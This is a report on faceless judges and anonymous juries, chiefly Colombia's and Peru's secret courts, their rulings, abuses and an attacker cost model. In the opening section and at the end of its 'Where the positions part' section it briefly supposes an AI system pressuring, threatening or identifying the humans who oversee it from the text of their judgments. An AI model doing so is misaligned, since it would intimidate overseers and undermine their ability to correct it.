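# Faceless Judges and Anonymous Juries: Hiding Decision-Makers to Protect Them

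## What it means to hide a decision-maker, and why it might protect

A faceless judge (or anonymous judge) is one whose name, face and often voice the court hides from the accused, the lawyers and the public. An anonymous jury is one whose members' names and other identifying details the court withholds from the parties, the public or both. The reason for both is much the same: anyone who wants to threaten, bribe or kill a decision-maker first has to know who it is. Colombia and Peru ran whole systems of faceless courts in the 1990s. Courts in the United States sometimes seat anonymous juries, and Mexico, Brazil and Ecuador have more recently debated or adopted their own versions of these practices. The reasoning may also apply to overseers, the people who evaluate, approve or correct what an AI system does, if a capable system could gain by pressuring them.

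In the late 1990s, a faceless court tried José Elías Guerra de la Espriella, a Colombian senator who had resigned, on charges that included taking money from Cali drug lords. The UN Human Rights Committee's *José Elías Guerra de la Espriella v. Colombia* (2010) sets out his account. Before the trial, he sat in darkened rooms facing a one-way mirror. Someone behind the glass questioned him through a loudspeaker in a distorted voice, and he answered into a microphone. A judge he never saw sentenced him to 90 months in prison. Eight more faceless judges heard his appeal and cut the sentence to 72 months. Colombia's government answered that he had known who the prosecutor was, and that he could have the evidence reviewed without knowing who the judge was.

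The Committee found that Colombia had violated his right to a fair trial, based on the lack of an oral hearing and the way the interrogations were run, not on the hidden names alone. Faceless courts have tended to combine several kinds of secrecy (hidden judges, closed hearings, sometimes hidden witnesses), and an objection to one is not always an objection to the others. A court could in principle hide its judges and still let the accused appear, speak and cross-examine.

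### What a court can hide, from whom, and for how long

The most obvious thing to hide is the judge's name. In Peru, judges went by codes and left their decisions unsigned, according to the UN's special rapporteur on judicial independence (Cumaraswamy, 1998, *Report on the mission to Peru*). A court can also hide only the face. In August 2026, Ecuador's judicial council approved a protocol that lets judges appear in online hearings as digital avatars (Jimenez Mora, 2026, *¿Jueces sin rostro en Ecuador?*). The council denies that this creates faceless judges (Jimenez Mora, 2026, *Judicatura aclara medida de seguridad para la justicia*). Whether it does depends largely on whether the accused can still learn the judge's name. A judge's voice and home address can also identify them, though the address is more useful to an attacker than to a defence lawyer.

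A court can also hide how each judge voted. Brazil Counsel's *Anonymous Judges Take the Bench in Brazil*, a law blog post, describes a new five-judge court that signs its rulings collectively, so no individual judge's name appears on them. Collective signature hides who decided what, but not who sits on the court. It also does not remove every trace of who wrote a ruling. Stylometry, which identifies an author by writing habits, is one method of deanonymisation, which means working out who a hidden person is from the traces that person leaves.

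Who the judge is hidden from matters just as much. A court may hide a judge's identity from the accused but not from the lawyers, or from the press but not from the accused or the lawyers. Hiding it from the state is much harder, because officials have to assign the judge's cases and pay the salary. In Peru, the president of the Supreme Court, whom the executive had appointed in 1992, picked the judges who would hear terrorism appeals, so the government could find out who they were even though defendants could not.

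That asymmetry is a problem if the state is itself a source of danger. *Concealing Justices or Concealing Injustice?* (Pahl, 1993) cites a study by the Andean Commission of Jurists of violence against Colombian judges and lawyers between 1979 and 1991. Of the 240 cases in which the study identified a perpetrator or cause, it linked 80 to paramilitary groups, 58 to drug traffickers and 48 to state agents, including soldiers and police. A mirror between the judge and the accused gives little protection against state agents, who accounted for a fifth of those cases.

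Partial concealment hides some identifying facts from some people but lets someone else check who the decision-maker is. This check matters mainly for recusal, the removal of a judge from a case because of bias or a conflict of interest. A defendant who does not know that the judge is the victim's cousin cannot ask for recusal, but an official who knows the judge's name might catch the problem. The equivalent for juries in the United States is voir dire, the questioning of possible jurors before a trial to find bias. It can be done without names, but the questioners then have less information.

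Secrecy can also be temporary or permanent. A court could release the judge's name after the verdict, which would protect the decision but leave the judge open to revenge. Keeping the name secret permanently protects the judge better but puts off any public reckoning indefinitely. The system itself may also have an end date. Colombia's 1991 Constitution provided for the faceless courts to end by 1999, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia*. Peru's justice minister gave a much vaguer deadline, telling the UN Human Rights Committee that the country's faceless courts should end once terrorism ceased to exist there.

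Hiding the decision-maker is different from hiding the person being judged. Some examiners mark scripts without names, and some orchestras audition players behind a screen, to keep the decision-maker's prejudices from affecting the result. A faceless court hides the judge's identity to guard against violence or bribery by the defendant. The judge can still see who the accused is, so any prejudices the judge has can affect the decision as before.

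### Silver or lead

Colombian judges and other officials in the fight against drugs often received the message *plata o plomo* (silver or lead) in their first week in office, meaning they could take a bribe or be shot. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) builds a formal theory of political influence around that choice.

In their model a pressure group wants something that an official has the power to give. It makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with a bribe if the official agrees and a punishment if he refuses. Agreeing has a cost for him as well, which may be a bad conscience or the risk of getting caught. He gives in when

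bribe + punishment avoided ≥ cost to him of the corrupt act.

Suppose a judge would need 100 to compensate him for a corrupt act. A group that can only bribe has to pay him the full 100. If it can also threaten him with something he would pay 70 to avoid, a bribe of 30 is enough. Threats also have a cost to the group, because some officials will refuse or be unable to comply, and the group then has to carry the threat out. But small threats and small bribes both cost the group little, and each further increase in either costs more than the last, so the group uses some of both.

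When a group can threaten officials as well as bribe them, it offers smaller bribes. Corruption also becomes more common, because favours too small to justify a full bribe become worth pursuing. Public office becomes a worse job even for corrupt officials, because the group offers only just enough to tip the decision, which leaves an official who takes the bribe no better off than one who refuses and is punished. Able people then stay out of public life, and the quality of officials falls.

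Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the group can deliver both the bribe and the punishment, and that the official believes it will. They do not model anonymity, but hiding the official's identity weakens that assumption. A threat to kill whoever signs the judgment is less frightening if the person making it cannot find out who that is. Bribery is also harder, because money offered to the wrong judge buys nothing and may bring the police. If hiding a judge makes threats harder to carry out, their theory implies that there should be less corruption and that better candidates should be willing to serve, in addition to fewer deaths.

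The theory also identifies a risk in giving officials legal immunity, which protects honest officials from malicious prosecution but also shelters corrupt ones from deserved prosecution. Dal Bó and colleagues find that more immunity reduces corruption where the justice system is weak and increases it where the system works well. In their model, immunity always helps if officials face only threats and always hurts if they face only bribes. Anonymity differs from immunity but plausibly involves a similar tradeoff, because hiding a judge's identity from a cartel also prevents journalists and defence lawyers from watching that judge.

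### How well hidden is well enough?

A rough answer needs only one inequality. It is this report's own simplification, not a result from Dal Bó and colleagues, and the numbers are purely illustrative. An approach, whether it carries an offer or a threat, pays the attacker if

q × p × V > c

Here q is the chance that the person approached is the right one, p is the chance that the approach works on the right person, V is the value of the verdict to the attacker, and c is the cost of one approach, including the risk of exposure.

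Suppose p = 0.5, V = 1,000 and c = 50. With a named judge, q is 1 and the approach is worth 500, ten times what it costs. If the judge is instead hidden in an anonymity set of 30, a group of 30 people any of whom could be the judge, and the attacker has no further clues, then q is 1/30. The approach is now worth only about 17, so he loses money by making it. He would break even with a set of ten.

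Colombia's secret courts were nominally well above that size. Pahl counted 82 judges, 49 of them trial judges, and a one-in-49 chance would make an approach worth about 10. But q depends on how many candidates remain after the attacker has researched the case. If he learns that it is in a city with only five such judges, q rises to 0.2 and the approach is worth 100.

Researchers who test deanonymisation usually report precision, the share of identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of all targets correctly identified. For an attacker who acts on an identification, q is precision. Low recall therefore offers less protection than it might seem to. A method that names one judge in twenty, but is nearly always right when it does, leaves that judge almost as exposed as if the court had published the name.

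How well concealment protects also depends on the value of the verdict and the cost of an approach. With 30 candidates, approaching one at random becomes worthwhile once the verdict is worth more than 3,000. Concealment is therefore weakest against the defendants with the most at stake, presumably the ones it was meant for, and most of the people they approach will be colleagues uninvolved in the case. Lowering the cost of an approach has a similar effect. If it falls below about 17, a random approach is worthwhile even at the verdict's original value.

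An attacker can also approach the candidates one by one. If he learns each time whether he has the right person, he needs 15.5 approaches on average to find one judge among 30. That costs 775, more than the expected gain of 500, so he should not start. With 15 candidates, he needs eight approaches on average, at a cost of 400, so the search is worthwhile even though a single approach would not be.

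The biggest omission is a threat sent to everyone at once. Dal Bó and colleagues recount that in June 2002 the FARC, then Colombia's main guerrilla group, demanded the resignation of 463 mayors, and that two months later two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. A message to a whole court is certain to reach the right judge, so q goes back to 1. If the message costs 50, like a single approach, but works only one time in ten because each recipient can hope that somebody else will be punished for the verdict, it is still worth 100. The comparison with the mayors is not exact, since the FARC knew their names and could see who had resigned, whereas a hidden judge can defy a threat without revealing himself. But that helps little if the attackers are willing to punish the whole institution. In 1985 the guerrilla group M-19 stormed Colombia's Palace of Justice and took 24 Supreme Court justices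 hostage. Pahl reports that 11 justices died when the army fought to retake the building.

The inequality also assumes that the attacker acts first. A corrupt judge could reveal himself to the defendant and offer to sell the verdict, and secrecy would make the sale harder for anyone else to detect. The inequality covers only violence meant to change verdicts, not revenge.

### Where the positions part

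The basic argument for hiding judges is that anonymity makes them far more expensive to reach, even if it might not protect them completely. Ernesto Carrazco, who directed Colombia's public prosecutors in 1997, made this argument to The Christian Science Monitor, but he accepted that most of the cases in the faceless courts did not need anonymity.

Opponents would not hide the judge at all. Carlos Rodríguez Mejía, a Colombian human-rights lawyer, asked the same newspaper how anyone could know that an unknown judge was impartial. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights made a related point about Peru, that defendants who cannot know who the judge is cannot assess the judge's competence either. Opponents usually propose security instead of secrecy, and the Wilson Center's *Blind Justice Always Has a Face* suggests better protection for judges in place of Mexico's proposed anonymity. Supporters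 of partial concealment think both camps treat identity as a single fact. They would keep the judge's name or face from the people most likely to do harm, but let somebody independent check for conflicts of interest.

Some of this disagreement is about values, in particular how much fairness to the accused a state may give up to keep its judges safe. But a lot of it is factual. Do the names actually stay secret? Rodríguez Mejía said that everyone knew who Colombia's judges were, and if he was right, q was close to 1 and the defendants gave up their rights for very little. Does hiding judges reduce violence against them, or does the violence rise and fall for other reasons? Can an insider's check replace a challenge from the defence, when the insider may work for the government that is prosecuting? Do people decide differently when nobody can hold them personally accountable? If the hidden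 decision-makers oversee AI systems, could a system identify a person from the text of their judgments alone, and would it need to, if it can influence whoever happens to be reading?

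## The case for hiding judges: Colombia's anonymous courts

On 16 August 1989, gunmen killed Carlos Valencia García, a superior court judge, as he stepped into a street in Bogotá. He had just given a speech implicating Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín drug cartel, in a recent killing. Such attacks killed 48 judges, prosecutors and lawyers that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Nagle (2000) writes in *Columbia's Faceless Justice* that the traffickers had declared war on the courts to make the government cancel its extradition agreements with the United States. They threatened, attacked or killed dozens of judges and prosecutors who would not take their bribes.

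Sources for longer periods differ on the dates. Pahl, using the Andean Commission of Jurists' study, reports 515 cases of violence against judges and lawyers between 1979 and 1991, of which 329 were murders or attempted murders. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Administration of Justice and Rule of Law* gives the Colombian government's figures, which also total 515 victims, 278 of them killed, but cover 1971 to 1991. These are almost certainly the same attacks. The later start date is probably right, because the study's average of 25 people killed or attacked each year fits 329 cases over 13 years (25.3 a year), not 21 (15.7). About 1,600 of Colombia's roughly 4,500 judges had received threats against themselves or their families.

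The attackers were unlikely to be punished. In November 1990 the government set a penalty of 15 to 25 years in prison for killing, torturing or injuring various officials, including judges. But courts had imposed a sentence in only 2.1 percent of the attacks in the Andean Commission's study. At that rate, even the maximum penalty amounts to an expected sentence of about six months. If a state can neither punish the attackers nor guard every judge around the clock, making judges hard to identify is one of the few options left.

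### From emergency decree to permanent law

Colombia's presidents created the faceless courts by decree, although the Christian Science Monitor credits Congress. *Sentencia C-392/00* (2000), a ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court, sets out the history. In 1984 Congress authorised specialised courts for terrorism, extortion and kidnapping for ransom. The same year assassins killed the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, and the government declared a state of siege, which let the president make law by decree. A 1987 decree created "public order" judges to try crimes against the security of the state. A 1988 decree took these judges out of the ordinary hierarchy and gave them their own appeal court. It also gave them drug cases, which overwhelmed them, so the government moved those cases to ordinary judges within the year.

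Colombia first introduced secrecy in 1990, for witnesses, through *Decreto 1191 de 1990* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 1990). The main step was *Decreto 2790 de 1990* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 1990), issued on 20 November and known as the Statute for the Defence of Justice. According to its preamble, terrorist and drug-trafficking gangs were still killing judges and others who took part in cases against them, and the state needed legal means to protect those at risk. Velásquez (1991), in *El Estatuto para la defensa de la justicia*, criticised the decree as one more in a series of emergency laws since 1984, improvised after each shock to public opinion so that the government would seem to be doing something.

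Decrees issued under a state of siege were supposed to be temporary. The 1991 Constitution kept them in force for at most 90 days, during which the government could make them permanent law unless a special commission objected. In October 1991 the government made the Statute for the Defence of Justice permanent in this way. A new code of criminal procedure followed on 30 November. It renamed the public order judges "regional judges" and their appeal court the National Tribunal. Its article 158 is the rule on hidden judges that lawyers cite most often.

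Under article 158, officials in regional cases could hide their identity "when there are grave dangers to their personal safety". At least on paper, this rule for judges was narrower than the one for prosecutors, whose identities the Prosecutor General could hide at his own discretion.

Even the permanent version had an end date. According to the Inter-American Commission, the regional courts were originally due to expire in 2002, and a 1996 law brought the date forward. That law, a statute on the administration of justice, required them to stop work by 30 June 1999 at the latest. (The Christian Science Monitor attributes the 1999 deadline to the Constitution, which seems to be a mistake.)

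### How a case ran

The 1990 decree gave the courts jurisdiction over a long list of crimes. It covered kidnapping, extortion, terrorism, rebellion and sedition, but also the illegal use of uniforms, the interception of official mail and failure to report terrorist activity. Drug cases qualified by weight, with thresholds of two kilograms for cocaine and ten for marijuana, while drug laboratories qualified regardless of output. The courts also took over cases already in progress, regardless of when the crime had happened. A 1991 amendment narrowed the list slightly by sending extortion cases worth less than five million pesos to other courts, unless the aim was terrorism.

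A case usually began with an investigation by the police or the army. The Inter-American Commission says that soldiers and police put their own reports directly into the case file, often without clearly identifying their sources, and that prosecutors and judges frequently treated those reports as important evidence. Some regional prosecutors had their offices inside military bases. The accused had no right to a bail hearing, so he usually waited in jail.

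Under article 293 of the 1991 code, a secret witness put a fingerprint on the statement instead of a signature. An agent of the Ministerio Público, an oversight body separate from the prosecution, certified that the print was the witness's. The version in the file left out the witness's name. A second, sealed record contained the name and anything else the judge might need to assess the witness's credibility. The judge and the prosecutor could see that record, but the defence could not. If the witness turned out to have lied, the secrecy was supposed to end.

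The trial stage had no public hearing. The judge communicated with the parties in writing, or from behind a mirror through a voice distorter, much as Guerra de la Espriella described. The judge signed the original decision, which officials locked away. The copy in the file was authenticated but unsigned, and Pahl reports that it carried only the judge's number. Each court had a chief of security who assessed threats, and armed escorts took the judges to and from work.

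Appeals went to the special tribunal in Bogotá. The Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 181 de 1988* (1988), as amended that year, gave it 12 judges in four chambers of three. Its members also signed their rulings but sent the parties unsigned copies, which the tribunal's president certified. Once he had certified them, the law presumed that the tribunal had assigned the case and counted the votes properly. These judges were less well hidden than the trial judges. Someone who approached a member at random would have had a one-in-four chance of finding a judge on the right panel, although he would normally have needed two of the three to change the result. Above the tribunal, the Supreme Court could hear certain extraordinary appeals.

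One feature of the appeal system heavily favoured the prosecution. The tribunal reviewed every acquittal, even if nobody had appealed, and every decision to drop a case or return seized property. A defender of secret courts might argue that cartels would bribe judges for acquittals, and that a second set of hidden judges made acquittals harder to buy. But the rule also meant that two courts had to clear an innocent defendant.

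The decree also gave each public order judge jurisdiction over the entire country from January 1991. In principle, any public order trial judge in Colombia could have been the one behind the glass, but each normally worked from an assigned location, so the pool of possible judges was much smaller.

### Why the Constitutional Court accepted hidden judges

Three citizens challenged articles 158 and 293, and the Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) upheld both on 18 February 1993. Its ruling, *Sentencia C-053/93* (1993), probably contains the fullest official defence of the system, because it includes the submissions of the justice minister, Andrés González Díaz, and the Procurador General, who heads the Ministerio Público.

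Defenders of the system argued mainly that a frightened judge is not impartial. González Díaz said that in Colombia's conditions secrecy could make judges more impartial by helping them resist pressure. The Procurador made a similar point about the original decree, which the government had issued when intimidation had seriously compromised judges' independence. If that is right, the alternative to a faceless judge in 1990 was a named judge who had received death threats, and a defendant who had no means of threatening anyone might well prefer the faceless one.

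The government also argued that the defendant could still defend himself fully, because he knew the charges and could see and dispute the evidence. The judge's name is not evidence, so hiding it does not change the case against the defendant. This argument is much stronger for judges than for witnesses. A witness's identity often is relevant to the evidence, because the defence may want to show that the witness has a grudge or was somewhere else at the time. The Court thought the safeguards dealt with this, since the judge knew who the witness was and the code did not allow a conviction based only on secret testimony. Later that year, the Court said in *Sentencia C-275/93* (Corte Constitucional, 1993) that such a conviction would violate the Constitution.

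The Court reasoned that anonymous judges were still accountable for their rulings because a legally identifiable person ran each case and signed the decision, whether or not the public knew the name. A judge who took a bribe could in principle still go to prison, because the state kept the signed original in a safe.

But the signature is useful only after something has gone wrong and somebody has a reason to look. It does not help a defendant find out beforehand that his judge has a conflict of interest. Under the 1990 decree, defendants could not ask for a judge's recusal during the proceedings. Judges had to declare any conflict themselves, and the appeal tribunal then decided whether to replace them. Nine days after upholding article 158, the Constitutional Court also accepted the ban on recusal requests, reasoning in *Sentencia C-093/93* (1993) that such requests would defeat the secrecy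 of judges' and prosecutors' identities. But the ban made a biased judge mainly responsible for reporting his own bias, a safeguard that worked best with honest judges, about whom defendants had the least need to worry.

The Court tied its approval closely to the emergency. It wrote that nobody could fully understand the rules without considering the violence in which the government had made them, and that they had become indispensable for investigating and punishing these crimes. It also relied on the condition in article 158, saying the legislature had taken care that officials would hide a judge or witness only when there were grave threats to life or safety. This claim about how the system would operate turned out to be the weakest part of the ruling.

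A dissent attached to the judgment accepted that drug traffickers and terrorists were killing judges, but denied that this justified a separate system of justice. It cited a study by the Procurador's own office, which found that the public order courts in Bogotá were producing few judgments and failing to achieve their purpose. It also quoted judges who had dissented when the Supreme Court reviewed the 1990 decree and had suggested, with some sarcasm, that the government consider withdrawing from the human-rights treaties it was ignoring.

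### Carrazco's defence and his admission

By 1997 the system had been running for more than six years. Carrazco, the head of the public prosecutors, argued that anonymity made judges harder to reach, but he claimed only that it provided a minimum guarantee of safety. He told The Christian Science Monitor that the arrangement would not make sense anywhere else in the world, but that the level of violence in Colombia justified some exceptions. He also worried about what would happen when the system ended, because he thought that guerrillas, paramilitaries and a weak state might leave Colombia worse off in 1999 than it already was. A faceless prosecutor in Cali said the country needed "super-judges" to deal with its "super-criminals".

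Carrazco then conceded that about 80 percent of the cases in the system did not merit anonymous judges and witnesses. He gave no data, so the figure is probably an informed guess, though he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. If it is roughly right, for every defendant who lost rights because his case was dangerous, about four lost them for no good reason. The figure also undermines the 1993 ruling, because the Court had accepted hidden judges on the understanding that officials would use them only against grave threats.

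Hiding judges even in cases that don't strictly need it may make them harder to identify. A judge who hears some cases behind a mirror and others in open court shows the public his face, voice and way of writing, which makes him easier to recognise in the secret cases. But Colombia could have avoided this risk without overusing secrecy by giving the secret judges only the dangerous cases and sending the rest to ordinary courts.

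The evidence on whether the system convicted more criminals is thin and second-hand. Pahl, relying on The New York Times, gives a conviction rate of about 70 percent in the secret courts against about 10 percent in ordinary ones. The Inter-American Commission cites a study by the National University of Colombia in which only 8 percent of the regional system's proceedings reached a final decision. The 70 percent and 8 percent figures could both be true if the first covers only cases that reached a verdict. In that case, five or six of every 100 proceedings would have ended in a conviction, and more than 90 would have ended without a final decision, in a system where defendants usually waited in jail.

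The Commission treats the 8 percent as evidence of failure. A defender could reply that, according to the same report, only 4 percent of reported crimes in Colombia reached a final decision in the early 1990s. The comparison is loose, though, because many reported crimes have no known suspect, while a proceeding in the regional courts often did. The jump from 10 to 70 percent is not very persuasive either. As Pahl points out, a state can always raise its conviction rate by taking away defendants' rights, and Colombia did that when it hid the judges. The figures don't show whether judges convicted more often because they were no longer afraid or because the defence could not question the witnesses.

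### Peasants, protesters and copied witnesses

The regional courts mostly tried ordinary workers rather than drug lords. In the National University's study, 25 percent of defendants were peasants, 18 percent street vendors, 9.3 percent manual labourers and 7.5 percent bus drivers. Robin Kirk of Human Rights Watch told The Christian Science Monitor that peasants in guerrilla areas were often accused of terrorism by witnesses they never saw, while people with political connections could avoid the faceless courts. Carlos Rodríguez Mejía, the human-rights lawyer, said that many cases of peaceful protest or civil disobedience had ended in terrorism charges there. A Colombian law professor gave Pahl similar accounts of student protesters in 1992.

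The occupations alone do not prove that these defendants were innocent or that their judges were safe. The danger to a judge comes from whoever has an interest in the verdict. A street vendor cannot afford an assassin, but a guerrilla group can, and it may care what a vendor accused of working for it says in court. Still, it is hard to reconcile a system designed for Pablo Escobar with a typical defendant who was a peasant or a vendor. Judging by Carrazco's figure of 80 percent, most of these defendants probably did not have a dangerous organisation behind them.

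The case of César Carrillo is better evidence, because officials investigated it and punished those responsible. Prosecutors charged Carrillo, a former president of the oil workers' union, the Unión Sindical Obrera, with terrorism. They held him in custody on the evidence of what looked like several secret witnesses, but they had copied one witness's testimony and given each copy a different code name. The Procurador's office sanctioned three prosecutors, and Carrillo was released several months later. One witness in the union case also revealed that he had been paid to testify in that case and others. The Inter-American Commission says that the army paid some witnesses by the number of convictions they helped obtain.

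The safeguards that the Constitutional Court had praised should have caught this. Each secret statement was supposed to carry a certified fingerprint, so the sealed records should have shown that the same person was behind every code name. Either nobody compared the records or the prosecutors did not follow the procedure. The defence, the only party with a strong reason to check, could not do so.

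Hidden witnesses caused most of the harm in Carrillo's case, so supporters of anonymous judges can fairly say that this scandal is not about the judges. Another case is harder for them to dismiss, because the commander of an army battalion had no trouble reaching the right official. In April 1996 the commander wrote to the judicial authority handling an investigation, asking it not to release a suspect and saying that witnesses had described the man's crimes. According to Eduardo Umaña, a defence lawyer whom gunmen murdered in 1998, the authority ordered the man's detention the following month and cited the letter as its grounds, apparently without interviewing the witnesses or reading their statements.

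The courts' caseload also leaned toward cases against guerrillas. In 1997 the regional prosecutor in Carepa, in the war-torn Urabá region, gave the Commission a list of more than 200 open investigations. The list included 117 cases of rebellion or terrorism with guerrilla suspects and only 13 cases of any kind against paramilitary groups, although the Commission had heard that these groups were responsible for numerous abuses in the area.

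### The defenders' reply

Carrazco responded that the system was overused but still necessary, which implies cutting back on anonymity instead of ending it. The Prosecutor General's office tried to do that in 1996 with a resolution making hidden identities an exceptional measure for judicial authorities. The Commission reports that the reforms also ruled out convictions based on anonymous witnesses alone. It called the restrictions important but insufficient, and defence lawyers told it that they had not yet had much effect. That is not very surprising, because the reforms largely repeated rules that officials had been ignoring for years. Article 158 had already limited hidden judges to cases of grave danger, and the code had banned convictions on secret testimony alone since 1991.

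Defenders have a better example in the Human Rights Unit, a group of 25 prosecutors who began work inside the regional system in October 1995. In 1997 and 1998 they issued more than 190 detention orders and charged 56 people, including soldiers and paramilitaries, whom the rest of the justice system rarely pursued. Many of the prosecutors received threats, and several, including a former director, had to leave the country. Prosecutors investigating the army had as good a claim to anonymity as anyone in Colombia. The Commission, which admired the unit, believed that it could have worked just as well without the regional system's special rules. The Commission may have been right, but the threats and exiles make that less obvious than it suggests.

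So the best defence is probably for a much smaller system than Colombia's. It would hide judges only in the cases that Carrazco thought deserved it, about a fifth of the total, and someone other than the prosecution would have to choose those cases. Colombia never really tested that version. Its officials had the power to hide people and few incentives to use it sparingly.

### What stayed secret after July 1999

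Congress passed *Ley 504 de 1999* (Congreso de Colombia, 1999) on 25 June, five days before the deadline. The law replaced the regional courts with "specialised" circuit judges within the ordinary court system. It also raised the drug quantities required for a case to go to these courts. The 1990 decree had sent cases involving more than ten kilograms of marijuana or two of cocaine to the secret judges. The new thresholds were 1,000 kilograms of marijuana and five of cocaine.

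The new law's version of article 158 did not mention judges, so from July 1999 the article no longer allowed the specialised judges to hide their names from defendants. Trials now included a public hearing, for which the judge could order security measures and call in the police or army.

Only some prosecutors and witnesses could still be anonymous. The Prosecutor General could hide the identity of prosecutors investigating certain crimes, such as terrorism, kidnapping, large drug cases and money laundering, if their lives or safety were in serious danger, but had to hear the Ministerio Público's opinion first. A different prosecutor, whose name had never been secret, then had to take the case to trial. Witnesses in grave danger could still sign with a fingerprint, but only if the Prosecutor General gave written reasons. The defence gained the right to cross-examine them, and anyone who had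 taken a reward as a police informant could not testify anonymously. That last rule looks like a response to the paid witnesses of the regional courts.

Some information from the old system presumably stayed secret after it ended, too. The 1999 law provided for the safekeeping of reserved rulings and records, which would include the signed originals that identified the faceless judges.

This compromise lasted less than a year. On 6 April 2000 the Constitutional Court struck down the remaining secrecy for prosecutors and witnesses, but allowed the specialised courts to continue. It held that in a public trial the parties must know who is investigating and judging the case. Otherwise, the accused could not object if an official with a conflict of interest failed to step aside. The state could protect witnesses without hiding their identities from the defendant.

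The Court said it departed from its earlier rulings partly because the exceptional circumstances had changed. It is reasonable to drop an emergency measure once the emergency has eased. But the Court's point about recusal did not depend on how many judges were being killed. It was just as true in 1993, when the same court accepted that defendants could not ask for a hidden judge's removal.

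## The case against: Peru's anonymous tribunals and the human-rights rulings

Peru introduced faceless judges in May 1992, about 18 months after Colombia, and much of the international case law against them comes from Peruvian cases. The system grew out of President Alberto Fujimori's seizure of power on 5 April 1992, when he dissolved Congress and began to rule by decree. According to Cumaraswamy, his government dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges, leaving five, and removed 130 judicial staff in Lima and neighbouring Callao in a single day. It appointed replacements without first assessing their qualifications, and by the end of 1993 provisional appointees held more than 60 percent of judicial posts. So the anonymous judges who tried terrorism defendants were often people the government had recently chosen and could easily move.

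### The government's reasons

Political violence killed 24,250 people in Peru between 1980 and July 1992, more than 10,000 of them civilians. The main insurgent groups were the Shining Path, a Maoist movement, and the smaller Tupac Amaru Revolutionary Movement (MRTA). Many Peruvians regarded the courts as corrupt and thought the Shining Path had intimidated the judges. Like Colombia, Peru hid its judges mainly to protect them from attack.

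Peru defended its laws before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states under the American Convention on Human Rights. In *Case of Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 1999), Peru's lawyers argued that terrorist violence had made exceptional criminal laws necessary. They accepted that the laws were drastic but said that defendants kept the minimum guarantees of a fair trial and that the Convention lets states suspend some rights in an emergency. Fernando Vidal-Ramírez, whom Peru appointed to the Court for this case, recalled that named civilian judges had tried terrorists throughout the 1980s while the violence spread from the countryside to the cities. He also noted that the Shining Path's attacks began to taper off after police captured its leader in September 1992.

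This is a good argument for changing the courts, but much weaker evidence that hiding the judges worked. The capture was the result of police work and came only four months after the decree. The government also changed sentences, rewards for informers and much else at the same time, so nobody could isolate the effect of anonymity.

### From charge to final appeal in 87 days

Two laws set up the system. *Decreto Ley Nº 25475* (Gobierno de Emergencia y Reconstrucción Nacional, 1992) covered terrorism, which it defined very broadly and punished with at least 20 years in prison. Decree-Law 25659, issued in August 1992, relabelled aggravated terrorism, such as using car bombs or leading a terrorist organisation, as "treason". Treason cases went to military courts and carried a life sentence, and even foreigners could be charged. DINCOTE, the anti-terrorist police, decided whether a case went to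 a civilian or a military court.

In a terrorism case, the police could hold a suspect for 15 days and cut off all his contact with the outside. His lawyer could step in only when the suspect began to give his statement. Once prosecutors filed the case, a judge had 24 hours to open an inquiry and order the suspect's detention. At first, the law did not let the judge release him during the inquiry for any reason. The inquiry lasted 30 days and could be extended by 20. A prosecutor then had three days to write the charges. The president of the regional court secretly chose the trial judges from all the senior judges in the district, and they had 15 days to hold private hearings and give a verdict. On appeal, another prosecutor had three days to give an opinion and the Supreme Court had 15 to decide.

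These limits add up to 87 days, not counting the time it took to send files between offices. Ordinary Peruvian procedure allowed four months for the investigation alone. Treason cases had even shorter limits, with ten days for the trial and five for the appeal. Four serving officers judged these cases with the help of a military lawyer.

Peru's law went further than Colombia's by making secrecy compulsory for every judge, prosecutor and court official in a terrorism trial. Trials took place in prisons or on military bases, with the same mirrors and voice distorters as in Colombia, and the sound was sometimes so bad that the defence could not understand the judges. Anyone who revealed a judge's identity faced five to seven years in prison, or at least 15 if he was a court insider or did it for money. These penalties presumably discouraged defence lawyers who recognised a judge from saying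 so, even to point out a conflict of interest.

The decree also restricted the defence in ways that had little to do with protecting judges. A private lawyer could represent only one terrorism defendant at a time nationwide. The defence could not call the police officers who had written the report behind the charges. Other prosecution witnesses, often people who said they had left the insurgency, could stay anonymous throughout the trial. On military bases, soldiers hooded the defence lawyers before leading them into the courtroom.

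Congress relaxed some of these rules from November 1993. It restored habeas corpus (the right to have a judge review a detention), dropped the one-client limit and let judges release people when there was too little evidence against them, although judges rarely did so. The UN Working Group's *Mission to Peru* (1999) commended the improvements, but noted that the authorities had applied the earlier laws in many of the cases the Group received.

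These courts tried many people. The Supreme Court received 3,662 terrorism cases between 1993 and August 1996. In November 1997 the head of the military courts told Congress that they had tried more than 1,600 civilians for treason since August 1992. His own breakdown suggests that he overstated the number, because 520 of those cases were still under investigation. The military courts had sentenced 1,067 people.

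### Pardons and repeated trials

In August 1996 Peru set up a commission to recommend pardons for people whom prosecutors had charged, or courts had convicted, without good reason to link them to terrorism. Its members were the national ombudsman, a representative of the president and the justice minister. By November 1997 it had received 2,464 petitions and had yet to evaluate 1,742 of them. By early 1998, when Cumaraswamy finished his report, 309 people had gone free.

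That is about 43 percent of the 722 petitions the commission had evaluated. This percentage is not the courts' error rate, because the dates do not quite match, innocent prisoners were more likely to apply, and the commission may have started with the clearest cases. But the government was admitting that it had imprisoned hundreds of people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Most of the unjustly detained came from rural areas, and 70 percent were heads of household. A pardon did not clear a prisoner's record, cancel his fine or compensate him. Vidal-Ramírez, who sympathized with the government's reasons, also acknowledged miscarriages of justice.

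These mistakes probably had more to do with informers' evidence and limits on the defence than with hidden judges. A "Repentance Law", in force from 1992 to 1994, offered insurgents shorter sentences or immunity in return for information, and lawyers told Cumaraswamy that it had led to the detention of many innocent people. The defence had little chance to question the informers or the police. Anonymity plausibly contributed indirectly to the mistakes. The court presidents drew the judges from every branch of the judiciary, so many reportedly had no experience of terrorism cases and relied on whatever the police gave them. Judges who convicted on bad evidence also didn't risk their reputations, because their identities were secret.

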